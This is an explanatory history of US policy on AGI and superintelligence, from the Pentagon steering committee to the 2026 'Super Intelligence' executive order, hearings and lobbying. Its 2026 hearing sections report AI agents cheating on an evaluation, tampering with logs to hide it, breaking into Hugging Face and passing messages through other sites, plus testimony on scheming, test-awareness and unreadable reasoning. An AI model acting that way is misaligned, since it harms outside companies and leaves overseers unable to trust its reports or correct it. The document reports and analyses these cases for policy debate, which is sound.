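Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was one of the four senators whose 2024 roadmap had asked Congress to define AGI and assess its risks. On 31 July 2025 he introduced a three-page bill, *Senate Bill 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior defence officials at the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI. This was a lower bar than the White House's 2016 definition, which covered the "full range" of cognitive tasks. The word "potential" lowered it further, since supporters of an existing chatbot might say that it already qualified.

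The defence law that President Trump signed on 18 December kept the committee but renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025).

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
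| Definition of AGI | Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, at least potentially | None |
| Strategy required | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopting, governing and overseeing advanced or general-purpose AI, with technical guardrails as well |
| Human override | Not mentioned | Committee must assess it |
| Money | Consider loans, guarantees and purchase commitments | Estimate broad needs |
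| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The members are the same in both, including the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. Section 1535 gives them six duties:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks;
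- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as frontier models, AI agents and chips modelled on the brain;
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
- analyse how advanced AI in Pentagon networks might affect future commanders;
- develop the strategy for adoption and oversight;
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and prepare defences against it.

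Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the defence bill included a definition of AGI, so Congress dropped it late. DefenseScoop's report on the compromise, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, had to use a definition from IBM. The roadmap had asked for a better definition of AGI, but the resulting law used the term without defining it.

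The omission may matter little for the first duty, which covers anything beyond existing systems, whether or not it is AGI. It matters more for the strategy, because officials can write about "general purpose" AI and discuss only the chatbots they already use. The broader name has also made AGI easier to overlook. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the law for members of Congress, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), describes the committee without mentioning AGI.

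Section 1535 is nonetheless more cautious than the bill. Rounds had asked mainly how the Pentagon could get AGI and what would happen if an enemy had it. The final text adds risk mitigation and requires the committee to examine "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". That wording comes in a passage on how AI might affect commanders, and the law does not mention catastrophe or extinction. But Congress had told named officials to consider whether people could overrule an advanced system, which the 2003 nanotechnology law did not do. Each duty follows the words "shall be responsible for", so the officials must consider the subject.

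### Waiting for the committee

The law gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to propose questions for it. The letter appears in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Almost all the questions were about China. Banks asked how Chinese leaders thought about AGI and superintelligence, and whether American agencies could detect secret data centres. He also asked whether AI might become so good at AI research that one side gained a lasting lead. Moran had raised the same possibility as a question of control. Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

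As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had met the deadline or whether the committee had held a meeting, according to *The NDAA*, an analysis by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for a legal research institute. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event, so the lack of a public record proves little. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

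Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the report would be thorough. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon, and may leave the work to subordinates who avoid the hardest disagreements. They meet once a quarter, so they might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 but doesn't have to produce anything else. But Basumallik and colleagues thought that sustained interest from even one or two members of Congress could keep the committee among the Pentagon's priorities.

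In his AI strategy of January 2026, however, Hegseth told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a system might not do quite what its users intend. Kraus pointed out that this is more tolerant of risk than the defence law. The strategy makes sense for a program that sorts maintenance records, where an error does little harm. Imperfect alignment would do the most harm in an AGI, and the committee has to write its policy inside a department that has already decided to put speed first.

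Members of Congress tried to add to the law in 2026. In June Banks asked the administration to ensure that any voluntary testing of frontier models takes account of AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). That month Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, offered an amendment to the next defence bill to create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion, autonomy and self-improvement.

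This is a stricter test than Rounds's because it compares machines with experts instead of people in general. It is also more useful to defence officials because it focuses on the abilities most likely to cause a disaster. Harrigan wanted the Pentagon to divide AGI into tiers, hold war games about it and plan with the companies for an emergency. Half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or equivalent experience, and the initiative would report to Congress every year. These changes would fix several weaknesses of the 2025 committee.

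Harrigan also asked for a study of whether the Pentagon should lead a centralised, highly secure project to build AGI. Unlike the commission's 2024 proposal, this raised the question of military command. An amendment offered to the Rules Committee has no force unless the committee lets it reach the floor and the House adopts it. Basumallik and colleagues reviewed the House and Senate drafts that summer and highlighted provisions on autonomous weapons, AI agents, procurement and incident reporting, but none on AGI.

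## 2026: hearings on rogue agents and the order to say "Super Intelligence"

In July 2026, while Congress was waiting for the Pentagon committee's views on general AI, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. By the end of September, two members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence, a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on "rogue AI", and President Trump had told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

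### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, were programs built on OpenAI's models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported the figures that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, gave senators. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

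The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests. According to Painter, they then spent days trying to hide this, for instance by interfering with logs and disguising how they had completed their tasks. He called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. METR's investigators had reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In 2023 Stuart Russell had warned senators about machines that pursue a badly specified objective too well. This looks like a case of it, since an agent trying to raise its score can attack Hugging Face without hostility towards it.

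Before July, members of Congress had mostly heard about experiments, such as the blackmail test that Jack Clark described to a House committee in June 2025. The Hugging Face case involved a real company that had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents in. But it is limited as evidence about AI in general, because OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills and its agents were already working on how to get into computer systems. An agent that books flights might never attempt such an attack.

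*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that, besides the July break-in, OpenAI's models had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups had found the agents passing messages through at least ten other undisclosed sites. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that policymakers did not know the full scale of the problem because companies might never report many incidents.

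On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, but not for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

### Sanders's briefing and the proposed ban

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged an hour-long private briefing on AI for senators of both parties on 16 September. Beforehand, he spoke of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

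Stan pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Sanders's programme gave senators less chance to hear the other side than Chuck Schumer's 2023 forums had, but it included someone who had studied a real incident. Like the forums, the briefing left no hearing record of what senators asked.

A week later Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the ban as applying to one type of AI. The sponsors were therefore using the word in its older, narrower sense, for machines that would far exceed people. If they had meant to ban all AI, the new department would have had little to oversee.

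The ban was the opposite of the crash programme that the commission on China had proposed in 2024. The commission's definition of general AI had included roughly what Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit.

The definition of superintelligence matters more in a ban than it did in earlier bills. In Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 bill, it only guided what officials should study. Under a ban, developers need to know before training a model whether it will be illegal, and nobody can reliably predict that. In 2023, Russell addressed a similar problem by proposing to ban particular behaviours, such as self-copying, which regulators can check for in an existing model. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reply that once such a model exists, it may be too late.

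Sanders wanted candidates to raise the issue in the autumn campaign. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." In early December he declared AI a "national emergency" and again called on Congress to ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

On 30 September a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Hawley, who chaired it, said that Sam Altman of OpenAI had declined an invitation to testify.

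Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He told senators that researchers were already seeing "scheming", in which a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing another goal. He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that frontier systems were improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. He asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

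Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read this text for signs of deception. Hobbhahn said researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was not entirely in English and that they could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable solution. Developers could train other models to translate, but he called this "a very brittle solution", presumably because people would have to trust the translating models.

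*Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) contains the hearing's fullest argument about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. He defined superintelligence as AI that is better, faster and cheaper than the best humans at everything. This is a little stricter than Nick Bostrom's definition, which allows for a few exceptions.

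Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards superintelligence and planned to get there by automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and they were starting to train it to do the rest of the research. He guessed there was about a 50 percent chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028. If they did, they would have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. People would be like the board of directors of a company that employed only AIs, and would depend on explanations written by AIs to know what was going on.

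He expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less readable. They are also becoming better than people at hacking, and might use that skill to hide what they have done. Kokotajlo added that the agents in the July attack had apparently undergone some alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. This is a problem for most of the proposals Congress had heard since 2023, which relied on testing models before release.

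The date is the weakest part of the argument because it is a personal estimate, though Hobbhahn also thought that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. The part about detection does not depend on the date. July's events support it only partly, because investigators found out what the agents had done despite their attempts to hide it, though nobody would have heard about an attempt that worked.

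Kokotajlo recommended much more openness about what happens inside AI companies. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested something like 10 percent instead. The rest could go to safety research and to products, which would also become cheaper. A cut this large would be hard to enforce unless the government knew what companies' computers were doing, so it probably depends on the openness he asked for.

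Hawley was more interested in liability. He had preferred lawsuits to a new agency in 2023, and he now put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought people could already sue under some existing laws, such as those on negligence and defective products. Criminal law is harder to apply, because prosecutors usually have to prove that a person intended the act, and nobody at OpenAI may have intended the attack. Ohm asked senators to consider strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. This would give companies a reason to take more care, but lawsuits would come too late to help in the kind of catastrophe Kokotajlo feared.

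Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described a case of misuse rather than loss of control. In an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system pointed a human attacker towards the network that ran the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The best defence against such misuse was ordinary security work, which Gaudette said many small American utilities could not afford to do properly.

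### The senators' dispute over China

Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who co-sponsored the 2022 law on catastrophic risk, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted to strengthen safeguards while continuing to develop AI. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said.

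Gallego disagreed with what he called "this whole China hypothesis". He asked why a country that had severely restricted the internet and social media would suddenly let rogue agents loose in an economy and society it controlled so closely.

Members had rarely challenged the assumption so directly at earlier hearings. Gallego made a good point about how China would use agents, but it does not fully answer Ernst. A government can tightly control which agents its citizens use while its laboratories keep building stronger ones. But Ernst was predicting what Beijing would do, and the commission on China had struggled to prove a similar claim in 2024.

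How much the disagreement matters depends on the measure. Kokotajlo's cut in computing power would slow American companies a great deal, so a senator who accepts everything Ernst said about China has a strong reason to oppose it. The same senator could still vote to let METR stay longer than six days or to require that agents be properly isolated in a test, because these measures would delay the companies very little.

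### What the order of 29 September changed

Trump announced the new name on 22 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, and signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", a week later. According to the order, American technology had gone far beyond what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence", and the new name better captured the technology's promise. The central passage, quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, credits "today's frontier systems" with doing much more than imitating or automating parts of human intelligence.

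These reasons apply only to the strongest models, but the order gives the name to all AI. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever counts as "artificial intelligence" under an existing federal law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That law covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Since 29 September, the executive branch's term has therefore included even spam filters, which are given the objective of catching junk mail, predict which messages are junk and decide where to put them.

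Earlier official definitions of general AI, from the White House's in 2016 to the one in Mike Rounds's 2025 bill, compared machines with people. The 2026 order uses a grander term, "Super Intelligence", but makes no such comparison.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains the order's scope. Agencies must use the new words in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". They do not have to rewrite regulations, contracts, grants or other documents already issued, and the order cannot change statutes. Federal law covers the same systems as before. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page by Inside the Suits that tracks the change, notes that the order sets no deadline for agencies to switch. The order does contain an odd instruction that the executive branch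 "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

The order also gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to submit draft legislation that would define Super Intelligence and address whether to change the existing definition of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported this deadline, which fell on 28 November. No draft seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still using the old legal definition to explain the order. Kratsios only had to send his proposal to the President, so he may have met the deadline in private.

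Kratsios could propose making Super Intelligence a legal synonym for AI, which would be simple but would require Congress to amend many statutes for no practical effect. Or he could reserve the term for the most capable systems, as most researchers do, but the government would then need another name for everything else. Wiley expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the United Nations Security Council, in which he discussed economic growth, scientific discovery and model testing, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation.

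### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed a separate White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord is voluntary. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

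On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to supervise the promises in the accord. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Inside the Suits could not find the text of the accord on the White House website the evening after the announcement.

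The accord had become more detailed by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This is more specific than the commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023, which Blumenthal had called unenforceable. But companies have only promised to meet the deadline, and missing it would not break the law. The value of an audit will also depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, as METR's six days at OpenAI suggest.

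Some members of Congress wanted binding rules instead. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which is close to the licence that Altman had described to senators in 2023. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, despite Vance's remarks about regulation.

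### Who adopted the new name

Government websites changed their wording gradually. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" on AI.gov and none of "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, the site's title had changed to "SI.gov" and "AI" no longer appeared anywhere on it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, announced that it was updating its wording.

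Officials sometimes applied the new term to earlier policies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the term became official, and to the Biden administration's "SI policies". It does not change the title of America's AI Action Plan. A reader of only the fact sheet might reasonably think that Biden had a policy on superintelligence, but his 2023 order did not even define AGI.

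Trump called people who still used the old term "the enemy", and on 27 October he wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" it. In Silverman (2026), *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities", but she did not mention its risks. Trump hinted at them on 4 December, when he said that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

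The executive order bound only federal agencies, so others could ignore it. On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever terms the federal government used. Dickey warned in *AI by any other name?* that organisations would have to manage two vocabularies, because federal agencies would write "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts still used "AI". The two terms would mean the same thing in some settings but not necessarily in all of them. A company that sells software to both the federal government and California now has to describe the same product in two ways.

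Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, spoke for members who wanted to keep the narrower meaning. In early December he guaranteed that from the following year Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu cannot control what other members say, but Congress writes the statutes, and the order does not change their wording.

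### The same words in a bill and a grant notice

After the order, the Energy Department announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed still had "AI" in their names. One, MAESTRO, is short for Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization. Another, AXIS, deals with "interfacial separations". These are research tools for particular scientific problems, and their names don't suggest a machine that outdoes every human expert.

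Sanders and Casar had used nearly the same words in their bill a few days before the order, but with a different meaning. A reader who applied the Energy Department's meaning to the bill would think it outlawed MAESTRO, AXIS and even spam filters. The department's notice, read with the bill's meaning, would suggest that officials were paying scientists to build what Sanders and Casar wanted to prohibit.

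| Where the words appear | What they refer to | Is a spam filter included? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | One type of AI, which the sponsors want to ban | No |
| Kokotajlo's testimony | AI better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper | No |
| Lieu's statement | A frontier language model at or near superintelligence | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence | Yes |
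| Energy Department notice | AI for scientific research, under the order's name | Yes, if scientists use one |

A court would be unlikely to confuse the two terms, since the order has no power over the words of a statute. Other readers may confuse them, because they differ in print only by a space and two capital letters and sound the same at a hearing. Before September 2026, a search of federal documents for "superintelligence" found discussions of machines far beyond human ability. The same search now also returns grants for geology software, so a rise in the number of results is no longer evidence that officials have become more interested in the idea.

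## The people, funders and companies behind the idea

Officials also heard about general AI outside hearings. Donors paid for advisers in Congress and research at think tanks, advocacy groups worked on bills, and companies lobbied. In 2026, rival networks spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Most of the payments are public, but it is much harder to show that any of them changed a law or an order. The best evidence concerns President Biden's 2023 executive order and the Pentagon committee that Congress created in 2025.

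### Open Philanthropy and Georgetown

Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AI in 2016, is the best-documented funder on the side worried about catastrophic risk. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and takes threats to humanity's survival very seriously.

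In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why. Its staff thought that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents, and that good advice would matter once AI forced major decisions. They also feared that CSET might draw attention to AI and lead to premature regulation. That fear counts against the view that the funder planned restrictions from the start, although an organisation describing its own grant has reason to sound cautious. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to almost $102 million.

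People from CSET appear repeatedly in the history of general AI in Washington. Helen Toner, who told senators in 2024 how seriously companies took AGI, had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, advised the Biden White House and then went on to head the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the government. He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, whose report barely discussed general AI. If he wanted the commission to focus on catastrophic risk, he had little success.

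The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested in 2021, later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan responded that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same hiring law. The documents show how he was hired, but not that a donor influenced his work.

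### Fellows in congressional offices

Open Philanthropy also paid to train advisers and place them in government. It advertised a fellowship on AI and biotechnology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped create in 2022, took over the programme. Fellows work full-time for one or two years in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, and Horizon pays them between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows non-profits to pay people who work in government.

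Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the programme to wide attention in October 2023. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who ran the Senate's closed forums with Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a licensing plan, had one who came straight from OpenAI. His spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.

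Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not choose which office a fellow joined. A 2022 document slightly weakens his answer about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

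Horizon later placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon's funding also appears to have broadened. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. About $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy donors, so the filings do not identify the original donors.

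A fellow's presence in an office is weak evidence that the fellow influenced its work. Rounds had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee in 2025, but no public document connects the two. Young had co-sponsored a bill defining general AI in 2017, five years before Horizon existed, and his office said that its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. Jim Banks, who wrote to the Pentagon about AGI in 2026, had also hosted a fellow. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on his bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. A fellow who knows the subject could easily suggest a witness or draft a question, but proving that one did would take emails, drafts or an account from someone in the office.

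### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The evidence about RAND is stronger because it includes what people there did. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity, and Matheny could decide how to spend both. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he wanted it kept private because it was not final.

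Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate a month later, so some staff members had probably seen a written plan for it before any company chief publicly called for licensing. In September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks, alongside CSET's director, Dewey Murdick. Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott had stressed biosecurity, and biological weapons were among the four threats in the framework that Romney published with three colleagues seven months later. A funded researcher's testimony plausibly influenced the senator's proposal, although other witnesses had frightened Romney too.

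In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had also helped shape Biden's executive order, including its requirement that companies report on their most powerful models. Matheny had told RAND staff in October that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. A researcher quoted by Liberty Nation, an opinion site, thought RAND had gone beyond technical help by being the first to recommend key provisions, and called it an "influence operation". The newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) also reported a wave of concern within RAND. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing RAND's analysis.

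Matheny's remark is better evidence than any grant because he made it to colleagues before the order came out. He may still have exaggerated, since leaders like to tell their staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from giving a briefing to writing a draft. He also didn't identify which passages came from RAND. In May, Altman had publicly suggested thresholds based on computing power and tests for self-replication, so the White House could have taken both from him.

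### Advocacy groups and the defence law

Two of the best-known groups campaigning on extinction risk have different backers, so critics who describe one network with one source of money leave out a large part of the movement. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before the centre organised its statement on extinction. The centre later set up a separate Action Fund to lobby. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it digital coins worth about $665 million in 2021.

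Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, makes the most specific claim to have influenced a law on general AI. In its account of the 2025 defence law, ARI says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of Section 1535, which created the Pentagon committee on advanced AI. Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who co-founded the group, told reporters he was paying for it entirely himself, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

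ARI described its other successes differently, saying that it "directly advocated" for security standards for military AI and "helped ensure" that a section on assessing AI models survived the final negotiations. These distinctions make its claims more believable, though advocacy groups also have to impress their donors. ARI does not say which phrases in Section 1535 it suggested, or whether it wanted the definition of AGI that Congress dropped. It praises the section both for preparing the Pentagon for AGI and for ensuring that the country "will not fall behind" in adopting it, so a group can bring general AI into a law without making the law mainly about catastrophe.

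Officials themselves asked for Gladstone's plan and the China commission's advice, but Gladstone already specialised in the dangers of AI when the State Department hired it.

### What the companies asked for

When the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that very powerful AI might be near, but they asked for different policies. Anthropic predicted systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, and asked for national security testing and tighter controls on chip exports. OpenAI, which had asked senators for compulsory licences in 2023, now stressed competition with China, proposed voluntary cooperation with the government and wanted protection from state AI laws.

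OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbying at first. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which opposed most rules for AI models that anyone can download, spent about $24 million lobbying on all issues in 2024. The disclosures describe lobbying topics only broadly and don't record what lobbyists said, so they can't show whether anyone brought up AGI in a private meeting.

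Companies and investors who opposed rules on catastrophic risk also had access to the highest officials. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in May 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order on government review of AI. Their influence was at least as direct as any Politico found at RAND, because they spoke to the president himself.

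### The money in the 2026 elections

Both camps then moved into elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president.

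Brockman warned the House in 2018 that general AI might come soon, but he did not ask for new restrictions. His later donations are consistent with that and show that not everyone who expects AGI wants strict rules for it.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit organisation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to its super PACs. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, want to make the AI industry's money a liability for politicians. The table uses results that Gage (2026) compiled in *The AI Factions* three days after the vote.

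| Network | Main donors | General-election record, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and his wife | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost, counting one man twice |

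Gage put total spending at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that wanted stricter rules. Another tracker put the total at $79 million. The two sides fought most fiercely over a Democratic primary in New York in June, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI".

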